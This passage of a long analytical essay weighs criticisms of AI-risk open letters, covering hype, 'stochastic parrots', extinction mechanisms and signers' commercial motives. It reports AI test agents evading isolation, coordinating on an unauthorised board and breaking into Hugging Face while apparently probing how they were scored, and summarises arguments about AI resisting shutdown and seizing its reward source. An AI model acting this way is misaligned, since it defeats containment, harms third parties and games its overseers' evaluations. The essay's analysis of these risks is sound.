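In remarks that Gizmodo quoted, ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, said it was too early to worry because fully autonomous AI was "more like a century than a decade" away, if it was possible at all. ITIF added, in a passage that IBTimes UK printed, that anyone who expected systems like IBM's Watson or a learning thermostat to take over the world misunderstood what AI is. Atkinson also thought that doomsday talk "spooks policymakers and the public" and could dry up funding for AI research, except for research on how to control it. He conceded that neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite, and that hardly anyone invested as much in AI research as Musk did.

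The prediction about money was wrong. Gizmodo pointed out at the time that Musk and others had just announced OpenAI, with a billion dollars behind it, and investors have since spent far more. Atkinson's forecast about full autonomy is harder to judge because he did not define the term. But less than eleven years after he made it, employees of the leading companies wrote in the Pacing the Frontier letter that their employers believed AI might soon do the research that produces its successors.

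The award mostly fails as a criticism of the open letters. Gizmodo traced it to FLI's letter of January 2015, but that letter asks for more AI research and does not mention an apocalypse. The line about "summoning the demon" that Atkinson quoted against Musk is not from the letter. Against the weapons letter, Atkinson argued that robots would spare soldiers' lives and that engineers might be able to program them to attack only known enemy combatants. He did not claim that the letter exaggerated what AI can do, and his second argument depends on fairly capable AI.

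### Digital minds

Emily Bender made the most detailed version of the charge in a Twitter thread that criticized the Pause Letter line by line. She called it "just dripping with AI hype", Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash* reported. Bender accepted that the laboratories might well be in an out-of-control race, but wrote that nobody had developed a "digital mind" or was trying to. She argued that the risks of large language models had never been about "too powerful AI", and urged policymakers to ignore the letter and listen to people who study how companies and governments use the technology to gain power.

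Much depends on what counts as a mind. Bender means something that understands language and intends to communicate. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), written two years before the letter, gives her reasons for denying this to language models. The paper argues that such a model learns by predicting missing or following words in text, so it picks up which forms of language tend to occur together. The text comes without the meanings that speakers attach to it, and without any experience of sharing a thought with a listener. When the output seems to make sense, the reader has supplied the sense, as people do automatically with any language they know. The paper therefore calls such a model a "stochastic parrot". Bender has not softened her view since. *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (Bender, 2026), the slides for a lecture, puts the "computational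 metaphor" first among the ways in which AI research and sales dehumanise people.

The point that AI systems lack understanding is a reasonable objection to the phrase "digital minds". It is a weaker objection to the warning, since a program that writes working attack code does the same damage whether or not it understands what it is doing. Lack of understanding would make the systems safer only if it limited what they could do. In 2021 Bender and her co-authors thought it did, writing that language models succeed only at tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". That claim about performance has since been tested on later models.

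Another claim in Bender's thread has held up poorly. The signers had written that nobody can understand, predict or reliably control the new systems, and Bender replied that people could understand them if companies disclosed their training data and the design of their algorithms. Disclosure would help outsiders find bias or stolen work, but it doesn't explain how a trained model produces a particular answer. *Stochastic Parrots* itself contains a counterexample. Google had published the design of its language model BERT and released the model, but researchers still needed a whole field of study, "BERTology", to work out what it had learned.

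Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called the problem "criti-hype". The historian of technology Lee Vinsel introduced the term in 2021. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that cannot do what its sellers promise, defines it as criticism that "both needs and feeds the hype" about a technology. The paper's main example is software that supposedly reads people's emotions. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act concentrated on mass emotional manipulation, which would require the software to work very well. A ban on such manipulation would do little for a job applicant whom the software had misjudged, and campaigners eventually got the drafters to attend to such cases.

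In their AI Snake Oil post, Narayanan and Kapoor accused the Pause Letter's signers of the same mistake. OpenAI had promoted GPT-4 with its scores on the bar exam and the American medical licensing exam, and the signers took these claims at face value. The signers meant to criticise the careless release of language models but helped to portray the companies as "creators of otherworldly tools". Narayanan and Kapoor also expected the exaggeration to lead companies to lock down their models further, making it harder for outside researchers to fix existing security flaws.

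Criti-hype is a useful word for a real habit, but critics who apply it to the letters must first show that the letters exaggerate what AI can do. A warning that a drug is dangerously strong also advertises its strength. If the drug is a sugar pill, the warning helps only the seller. If it really is that strong, people need to know, even though the seller may enjoy the publicity. The charge of criti-hype therefore describes the harm the signers did if they were wrong about AI's powers, but it is not evidence that they were wrong.

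Gebru and colleagues thought that such vocabulary leads people to trust chatbots too readily and shifts blame from the builders to the machine. The Pause Letter does give a company's lawyers some support for shifting blame, since it says that "not even their creators" can control these digital minds. But the signers also asked for liability for harm that AI causes, and admitting to having no control usually makes a builder's legal position worse, just as the keeper of a tiger cannot use the animal's unpredictability as a defense.

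A case from 2026 suggests that AI developers do not escape blame so easily. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the company where Margaret Mitchell was working when she co-signed Gebru's statement. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport also blamed OpenAI. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he compared the company to a firm that sends a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the motorway in the hope that at least one will not crash.

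### A disputed footnote

The Pause Letter opens with the claim that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity". The signers say that "extensive research" has shown this, and a footnote lists twelve works in alphabetical order, starting with *Stochastic Parrots*. Gebru responded indignantly: "They basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper?" She wrote that one of the paper's main points was that much of the harm comes from *claiming* that language models have human-competitive intelligence.

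Her complaint is easier to judge if we separate the two claims in the letter's sentence, that there are profound risks and that they come from systems with human-competitive intelligence. The paper offers plenty of support for the first claim. Bender and colleagues warned that models would absorb and amplify racism and sexism from their training data, and that people could extract private information from them. They also anticipated the signers' question about propaganda. They cited an experiment in which researchers got GPT-3 to write in the voice of a conspiracy theorist, and pointed out that extremists could easily fill message boards with such text, so that a potential recruit would feel surrounded by people who agreed.

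"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," by Bender and colleagues, says that "no actual language understanding is taking place" in language models, and several of its examples of harm depend on that lack of understanding. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. A more capable system would not have put him in danger, because the danger came from a fluent but wrong translation that the police believed.

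The complaint is largely justified. The signers cited a paper about the dangers of unintelligent systems as proof of the dangers of intelligent ones. "The opposite" fairly describes the two sides' disagreement about why language models are dangerous, but both agree that they are. Gebru also slightly overstated her paper's emphasis on hype. The paper does warn that hype misleads the public and researchers, but it spends far more space on energy use, badly documented data, bias, and readers who mistake fluent text for meaning.

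Taking *Stochastic Parrots* off the list would not weaken the case that highly capable AI is dangerous, since several of the other eleven works argue that it could be catastrophic. But it would make the research look less united. A reader who saw Bender and the superintelligence theorist Nick Bostrom in the same footnote might well have concluded that their two camps agreed. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell objected that the letter treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given". When the Future of Life Institute answered its critics that week, it defended its view of AI's abilities but did not address the citation.

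In a footnote, the letter cites two documents for its claim that AI was "becoming human-competitive at general tasks": OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. The lead author of *Sparks*, Sébastien Bubeck, was then at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and later joined OpenAI. Both documents may be accurate, but because they come from the developer and its partner, they are weak support for a claim on which so much of the letter depends. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* describes a public debate the museum held between Bubeck and Bender on whether chatbots really understand anything.

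At an MIT event in April 2023, Sam Altman said that an earlier version of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," he said, calling the letter "sort of silly" in that respect (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model*, 2023). The published text does not mention GPT-5, so the error discredits only the draft, but it suggests that the drafters were partly guessing about what went on inside the companies.

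Altman also complained that the signers had left out the safety problems of things OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4, which had just gained plugins that let it act on a user's behalf. He said the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". About six weeks later he signed the Extinction Statement. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) remarked that the statement, at 22 words, hardly has room for more nuance.

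### Extinction by what means?

A week after the Extinction Statement came out, the computer scientist Andrew Ng responded in a letter to his readers, *Existential Risk?* (Ng, 2023). Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, wrote that he respected Hinton and Bengio but did not understand how AI could lead to human extinction. He planned to talk to people who might explain it to him. He also passed on the investor Marc Andreessen's argument that new technologies regularly cause panics. People once believed, for example, that elevators caused brain fever and that recorded sound harmed babies.

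Ng acknowledged that his objection was a puzzle and not a refutation. The history of panics is weaker evidence of exaggeration than it seems, because it includes only alarms that turned out to be false. A list of warnings about hazards like asbestos and leaded petrol would suggest the opposite. Yann LeCun made a related objection in June 2023, when he compared worrying about the safety of human-level AI to asking somebody in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. His comparison is an argument against detailed safety rules for an unknown design. It is a weaker argument against a statement that asks only for the problem to have priority, and weaker still now that companies are building systems that do much of what he thought was distant.

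*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards and two other researchers at Montreal universities and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, went further than Ng and worked out what extinction would require. They set aside their doubts about whether superintelligence is possible and looked at how one species has wiped out another in the past. They argue that greater intelligence was not the decisive factor. A species eliminates another by outcompeting it for resources, hunting or consuming it, or altering its environment. In the Late Devonian, for example, spreading plants probably changed the atmosphere enough to help kill three quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants.

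Richards and colleagues then apply this to AI. It does not compete with us for resources, because people supply them by mining the metals, running the power stations, making the chips and laying the cables. An AI that killed us would soon stop working, and a superintelligent one would presumably realise this. It could do without us only if the economy were fully automated, and robotics is nowhere near making that possible. It cannot hunt us unless governments give it weapons of mass destruction, and we decide how much energy its data centres use. Each of these steps is a "checkpoint" at which people would notice that the danger had become more realistic and could intervene. Richards and colleagues don't call extinction impossible, but they deny that it deserves the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war.

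This is the best of the arguments about mechanism because a reader can see which step to dispute. AI's dependence on people protects us only as long as it lasts, and the companies are trying to automate as much work as they can. Even a machine that needs some people doesn't need eight billion. Checkpoints help if somebody is willing to stop at them, but the signers of the Pause Letter feared that competition would prevent this. The essay deals mainly with an AI that goes rogue, whereas the Extinction Statement refers to "extinction from AI", and a signer could have been thinking of terrorists who use AI to design a pathogen. Richards and colleagues discuss deaths from misuse, perhaps millions, but they do not examine whether misuse could cause extinction.

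Defenders can reply to all three critics that a short statement need not spell out arguments that its signers and others have made at length elsewhere. This is a good reply for the Pause Letter, because its first footnote cites several such arguments. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that an AI system pursuing almost any large goal will find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off, and that a capable enough system with the wrong goal might therefore permanently take power away from people. Another cited work, by Michael Cohen and colleagues, argues that if a system that learns from rewards can reach whatever determines its reward, it may earn more reward by taking control of that than by doing its task.

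This reply is weaker for the Extinction Statement, which has no footnotes and whose signers may have had different mechanisms in mind. Even Ng, an expert in the field, had to ask others how AI could cause extinction after reading it. The statement could still be true, but it offers only its signers' authority and no argument to check, so it gives readers who doubt that authority no reason to worry.

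### What has happened since 2023

Some of these disputes were about facts, and there is now more evidence about them. Whether people had good reason for a claim in 2023 is a separate question from whether it is true today, because a forecast can come true by luck or fail despite careful reasoning.

The signers wrote that AI systems were "now becoming human-competitive at general tasks". At the time, GPT-4 could pass a simulated bar exam, explain mathematics and write code. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that exams designed for people are a poor measure of usefulness in the real world. They had a point, since lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions, and the signers had no good measurements of ordinary work. The word "becoming" described a trend, but FLI had dropped it by 31 March, when its staff wrote that current systems were "already human-competitive at a very wide variety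 of tasks". The evidence in March 2023 supported the claim of a rapid trend better than this stronger claim.

The claim has since largely come true, on the kind of evidence its critics wanted. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) looked at research tasks that its staff had given to AI agents and that would take a person two to four hours. In October 2026 the agents finished an estimated 46 per cent of these without help, up from 23 per cent in March. Their performance was more uneven than a human colleague's would usually be. They managed 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

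Mathematics is a harder test of the view in *Stochastic Parrots*. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder (2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. This does not refute Bender's philosophical point, because one can still hold that the model understood nothing. But if so, manipulating linguistic form is enough to settle a problem that mathematicians had failed to settle for eighty years, and we can no longer infer much about what such systems cannot do from their lack of understanding.

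Newport grants that agents built from language models are useful, but argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have no idea how to build a superintelligence and are "many, many key technical innovations away" from one. He dismisses the hope that models will work out the missing steps themselves as an idea that futurists have peddled since the 1960s. An old idea can still become practical, and the speed of progress over the last three years is a reason for caution about how many innovations remain. However, human-competitive performance does not guarantee that superintelligence is near. Newport still wants somebody to intervene because, he argues, the companies' belief in superintelligence makes them reckless.

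The record on propaganda is mixed. The signers feared that AI would produce a flood of it. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that spreading falsehoods is harder than writing them, and the evidence available in 2023 better supported their view. But neither side knew how persuasive AI could be once people were paying attention to it.

AI can be very persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI beat debate champions at changing minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to what the letters' signers fear. It gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, the chatbot had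 shifted their opinions by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which it argued openly.

The difference makes sense if persuasion depends on engaging with someone's reasons, which a chatbot can hardly do while pretending to help with something else. It also partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Propagandists now have a tool that works, but it works best on people who will argue about politics with a machine, and finding those people is a problem of distribution. Both experiments studied conversations, while the signers seem to have meant something more like a flood of millions of fake posts and articles. No comparable experiment has measured the combined effect of such a flood on what people believe.

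The claim about control had the strongest support in 2023, some of it from the critics. The signers wrote that nobody could "reliably control" the new systems, and the leaky chatbots that Narayanan and Kapoor described were a minor example. The signers also raised, as a question, the much larger possibility of losing control "of our civilization", but the evidence for that was almost entirely theoretical.

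The break-in at Hugging Face falls somewhere between the two. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had been testing agents' hacking skills and had supposedly kept them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR found that they seemed to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them more than to steal the answers. This looks much like the mechanism that Cohen and colleagues described in a work cited in the Pause Letter's footnote, in which a system goes after the source of its reward, though trying to learn how a test is scored is still far from seizing power.

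Newport gives a less alarming account of the same event. He writes that OpenAI took a common technology, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran a large number of agents with poor containment because it wanted a good result on a hacking test. He expects more such "cyber mayhem", not catastrophe. His account is compatible with METR's, because OpenAI could have been negligent while its agents did things it neither planned nor noticed in time. Carelessness hardly makes a company that lacks reliable control of its systems safer. The incident confirms the signers' sentence about reliable control on a much larger scale than the leaky chatbots of 2023 did. It leaves their question about civilisation open, but it weakens the grounds for Richards and colleagues' confidence that people will recognise a checkpoint and stop there, since the agents were already inside another company's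 computers.

The signers wanted to step back from "ever-larger" models. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that concern about size was already out of date, because over the previous six months new abilities had come mainly from linking models together and connecting them to the outside world. This was hard to establish in 2023. OpenAI had not revealed how large GPT-4 was, a secrecy that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves criticised, so outsiders could not tell how much of its improvement came from size.

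They were strikingly right about size. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the recent growth in abilities came from better algorithms. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable at the time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also fit the prediction that new risks would come from models connected to real systems.

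But Narayanan and Kapoor expected new capabilities and risks to come "primarily from the thousands of apps" that other developers were building around existing models. That prediction has proved less accurate, because the underlying models kept improving as a few laboratories found better ways to train them. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The signers of the Pause Letter chose a poor measure in "ever-larger", but they were right to focus on the underlying models.

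## Do the signers' interests discredit the letters?

Few readers can test a language model or judge a theory of how one might escape control, so most have to take the signers' word. Critics therefore ask what the signers stand to gain. They charge that Elon Musk backed the Pause Letter to slow down a rival, that the heads of AI companies signed the Extinction Statement to get rules that would shut out competitors, that these executives kept building what they called dangerous, and that the letters serve longtermism more than public safety.

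### How much a motive matters

A signature is good evidence of danger only if the signer would probably not have signed if the danger weren't real. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 19. She thinks an expert with nothing to gain is six times as likely to sign a warning if the danger is real as if it isn't. His signature should raise her odds to 6 to 19, or about 24 per cent. An executive whose company profits from the warning might sign almost regardless. If he is only 1.2 times as likely to sign when the danger is real, his signature should raise her estimate to about 6 per cent, and if he would sign either way, her estimate should stay at 5. His motive can make his signature worthless as evidence, but it gives her no reason to lower her estimate below 5 per cent.

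By the same reasoning, a warning that goes against the speaker's interests deserves more weight. The blogger Scott Alexander gives several examples in his defence of the warnings, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions, because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives". People rarely do this for a belief they don't hold. They can still be wrong, so their sacrifices are better evidence that they are sincere than that they are right about AI.

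Alexander also points out that researchers with no company to promote are worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 people who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics, more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. People who answer such surveys may be more worried than those who ignore them. The executives were worried before they had AI companies to promote. Dario Amodei was debating the risk from superintelligence in 2013, when he had no job in the technology industry. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

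The signers who founded AI companies probably didn't invent the fear as advertising. It seems more likely that they already thought AI would be immensely powerful when they started. They may still have found the fear useful since then.

Critics of the letters have interests too. When the Pause Letter appeared, Yann LeCun worked for Meta and Margaret Mitchell for Hugging Face, which depends on people being free to share models. Kahn noted that Andrew Ng, who called a government-imposed pause "anti-competitive", ran Landing AI, which helps businesses use computer vision. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his shares should also discount these critics' reassurances a little.

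### Musk's money and OpenAI's lead

The charge of rivalry begins with FLI's finances. Reuters reported in March 2023 that the Musk Foundation was a major donor, correcting an earlier version that called it "the primary" donor. Musk gave FLI $10 million for safety research in January 2015, days after its first letter. But in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it tokens worth about $665 million on paper, far more than Musk is known to have given. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the Pause Letter. Tegmark found it "quite hilarious" that people thought the aim was to slow down Musk's competition.

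Musk's own conduct is harder to dismiss. Nevada's company register dates his AI company, xAI (registered as X.AI Corp.), to 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the date on the letter, though people often say he founded it soon after signing. He announced the company in July and released its first model, Grok, in November.

In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* (Spinellis, 2023), posted the day after the letter reached the press, the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis explained how the letter could help such a newcomer. Since GPT-4 was then thought to be the most powerful model, OpenAI would have had to pause while everyone else improved their models until they matched it. Spinellis noted that many of the signers worked for companies that needed this time. Musk, for example, could have built Grok without breaking the pause he had called for, since xAI itself rated Grok below GPT-4.

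If OpenAI wasn't going to train GPT-5 for some time, as Altman said, its rivals had that time to catch up anyway, and a pause would have given them an extra advantage only from the moment OpenAI wanted to start. The limit the signers chose also has an innocent explanation. They feared systems more powerful than any that existed, so it made sense to set the limit just above the best existing one.

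Spinellis calls the letter hypocritical and thinks the risks it describes are mostly unproven, but his objection to its threshold is an argument for a stricter letter. He wanted a lower threshold, to cover more companies, and a longer pause, because he thought democracies couldn't write the necessary laws in six months.

Critics seldom mention that another signer, FLI co-founder Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Anthropic was also behind OpenAI in March 2023, but the pause would have applied to it as soon as it caught up. Prominent signers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had no competing laboratory. Musk's interest is relevant, but the letter would keep most of its scientific authority without his signature.

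### Are the letters longtermist?

Timnit Gebru and her co-authors wrote in March 2023 that the Pause Letter's imagined risks are the focus of "a dangerous ideology called longtermism". In a 2024 paper, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres extended the charge to a family of beliefs about transcending human limits, which they trace to eugenics. They worry that longtermism can justify almost any neglect of living people. If the future might contain trillions of lives, even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction could outweigh every benefit to people alive today.

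The connections to longtermism are real. The Pause Letter cites Nick Bostrom, whose work helped found longtermism. Open Philanthropy gave CAIS about $5 million in 2022. This grant-maker is close to effective altruism, the movement in which longtermism developed.

Longtermism, however, is mainly a view about how bad extinction would be, not how likely it is. Unless the chance of extinction is minute, the case for caution doesn't depend on counting future generations. Geoffrey Hinton has put the danger at between 10 and 50 per cent, according to Alexander. If he is anywhere near right, people who care only about their own grandchildren have reason enough to sign. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued similarly in 2023 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts only present citizens, already supports governments spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

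Longtermists who have built a career and a moral outlook around extinction may still be too quick to accept evidence for it. This is a fair reason to check their probability estimates against other people's. But longtermism would be a poor explanation for why evangelical leaders signed the Superintelligence Statement, and Gebru and Torres themselves argue that the same family of beliefs drives the people racing to build AI. If these beliefs motivate both sides, they are little help in judging which side is right.

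### Did the company heads want rules that protect them?

Lazar and colleagues also objected that the industry leaders who signed the Extinction Statement had proposed rules that would "further cement their power". They warned against people who want to "profit from bringing the people fire, and be trusted as the firefighters". The statement itself proposes no rules, but two weeks before its release Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models.

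A licence can protect the companies that already have one. If meeting the conditions costs $10 million a year, a company with billions in revenue can easily afford that, while a start-up may never open. Economists call this regulatory capture when the regulated firms have shaped the rules to suit themselves. Firms can also capture regulation by weakening it, for example by replacing binding duties with voluntary ones. A company that wants to keep out newcomers should support costly, binding rules, whereas one that wants fewer constraints should oppose them.

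Bills from the following years provide a test. California's SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk, would have applied to models costing more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, submit to audits and be able to shut the models down. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, and in 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower law that mainly requires disclosure. During 2025 Congress also considered barring states from regulating AI for ten years.

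| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Overriding state laws, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European schemes instead | Asked the White House for relief from state rules |
| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs | Endorsed it | Opposed the ten-year ban |
| Google | Opposed it | Left opposition to trade groups it backs | In favour |
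| Meta | Opposed it | Called the signed law a positive step | In favour |
| Andreessen Horowitz (investor) | Opposed it | Questioned whether such state laws are constitutional | In favour |

OpenAI is the clearest case of a company that asked for regulation in 2023 and later argued against proposed rules. In May 2023 Altman asked a Senate committee for a licensing system. In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the author of SB 1047 that the bill would slow innovation and that regulation should be left to the federal government. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that making companies get approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous". If OpenAI had wanted licensing in order to keep out competitors, it probably would not have argued against such a requirement later.

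Google's record is similar. Demis Hassabis, who runs its DeepMind division, signed the Extinction Statement, but Google opposed SB 1047 and its lobbyists pressed for the ten-year ban, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. Axios reported that in July 2026 Hassabis proposed a standards body that would test models before release. The industry would fund it and the federal government would oversee it. A regulator that depends on the companies for its budget is at obvious risk of capture by them, though Hassabis suggested that the body's reviews could eventually become binding.

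Meta and Andreessen Horowitz fought the rules hardest, but nobody from Meta's leadership signed the Extinction Statement, and Marc Andreessen mocked such warnings. The AI Now Institute wrote that large parts of the industry fought SB 1047 "with all their might", even though it covered only a narrow class of models. This opposition is good evidence that AI companies dislike binding rules, but poor evidence that they warned about extinction in order to get them.

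The charge of supporting regulation to keep out competitors fits Anthropic best. It has supported rules more often than its competitors, and it already published much of what SB 53 requires, so the law required little more of it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei replied that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main duties and that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. The exemption is a strong answer because it spares the small rivals that the law would supposedly keep out.

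But Anthropic has not always wanted strong rules. Before it came to favor SB 1047, it asked for changes that would stop the state from acting before any harm had occurred, and it got much of what it wanted. When New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called it too broad and worried about small companies. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that it didn't apply to small companies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the weaker version that Governor Hochul signed that December.

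Political donations follow the same pattern. Leading the Future, a group that supports candidates who favour light national rules over state laws, said it raised more than $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Brockman's wife, and its first target was Bores, a candidate for Congress. Meta set aside about $65 million for its own political committees. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want safeguards on AI. Sacks could call that $20 million an investment in favourable rules, but the far larger sums went towards having fewer rules.

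On this record, the companies whose leaders signed the Extinction Statement mostly tried to soften binding rules, and only Anthropic regularly supported any. This gives readers reason to doubt executives who say they welcome regulation, but it doesn't support the criticism that the talk of extinction was a trick to bring regulation about.

### "You could just stop"

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei have all released far more powerful models since they signed the Extinction Statement. Musk had earlier faced a similar complaint of inconsistency over the Pause Letter. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose work that letter cites, told Reuters that it was "pretty rich" for him to sign a letter that warned about propaganda, given the reported rise in misinformation on Twitter after he bought it.

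Hypocrisy is weak evidence against a warning, since a doctor who smokes may still be right about lung cancer. But if someone says that a machine might kill everyone and then builds it, we may reasonably wonder whether that person believes the warning.

The usual defence is that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by competing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all held back. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI race that July. A company that stops alone loses its customers and staff, and somebody else produces the technology a few months later. On this account, a company is not hypocritical if it races while asking a government to restrain everyone.

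The comparison is incomplete because in the textbook case the one who keeps competing wins a prize. If the danger is that the builder of superintelligence loses control of it, the winner dies along with everyone else, and there is no reason to build it first just because a rival otherwise would. The defence must therefore also claim that this company would build it more safely than the others. Amodei openly makes that claim and calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a careful company at the frontier raises standards for the whole industry.

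Nate Soares, who fears AI more than the company heads do, says in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that he is unsure whether it is right to build something that threatens everyone because you would build it more safely than others would. But he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater one to "*change the circumstances*" that force the choice, and he thinks Amodei is not meeting it. When a television interviewer asked in September 2026 whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject and then said the chance of things going wrong was not all that high.

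Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed the Pacing the Frontier letter. By Soares's standard, this should count in their favour, because the letter is an attempt to change the circumstances. It came seven weeks after Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, pointed out that it also came only days after some of the same companies had championed openness. OpenAI, but not Anthropic, had just joined Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta in a letter defending models that anyone can download, and a technology is hard to slow down once anyone can download it.

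Critics responded within hours. The most common complaint, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), was that the signers wanted the government to stop work they could stop themselves. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky mocked them for it, and Samira Khan accused them of showing off their morals without acting. The policy analyst Adam Thierer objected that two leading companies were asking for worldwide limits on a whole industry, which he thought would bind America and leave China free. The newsletter itself argued that outsiders will take "competitive pressure" to mean that the signers are unwilling to stop making money while others still make it, and that people this senior could have proposed a date, draft criteria or a coalition.

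The signers answered some of these criticisms. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy called it the first reasonable letter of its kind because the laboratories can't do what it asks on their own. Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, mentioned antitrust problems. This is a good point, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, and companies that agreed to slow down together could end up in court. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. All three comments appear in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, which endorses the letter and complains that opponents treated a request for the ability to slow down as a demand to do so.

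These replies don't fully answer the newsletter's complaint. The companies could have published how fast their own systems were speeding up research, or drafted the criteria for a slowdown. John Schulman of Thinking Machines said in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that he wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

The capture charge against this letter also has a problem, because who benefits from a slowdown depends on its design. Spinellis thought in 2023 that a pause would help the companies that were behind, while critics in 2026 thought that pacing would protect the companies in front. Either could be right. A ceiling on how capable a model may be lets laggards catch up with the leader. A licence that only established companies can afford keeps laggards out, and a rule that slows everyone equally preserves the leader's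 advantage. The employees asked for tools without choosing among these designs, so the letter contains no specific scheme that critics could call capture. Critics can look for capture when somebody writes the rules.

Encode AI, one of the two nonprofits behind the letter, is also an unlikely front for OpenAI. It had co-sponsored SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode's lawyer Nathan Calvin, who had been campaigning for SB 53. Other people have also checked the letter's claims for themselves. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a guest post on the blog Noahpinion, found evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research but was less sure how much that would speed up AI or how severe the risks would be. It still supported some preparation.

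In September 2026 the warnings began to cost the companies money. Amodei published an essay calling for a deliberate slowdown, and within a day the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him. AI shares fell that week. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, which gave them a strong incentive to keep going. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale. These events count against the view that talk of danger is a way to push up share prices. But Anthropic went ahead with its sale in November. Two weeks earlier, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a finding that the company was developing AI twice as fast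 as the year before.

### The charge becomes a letter

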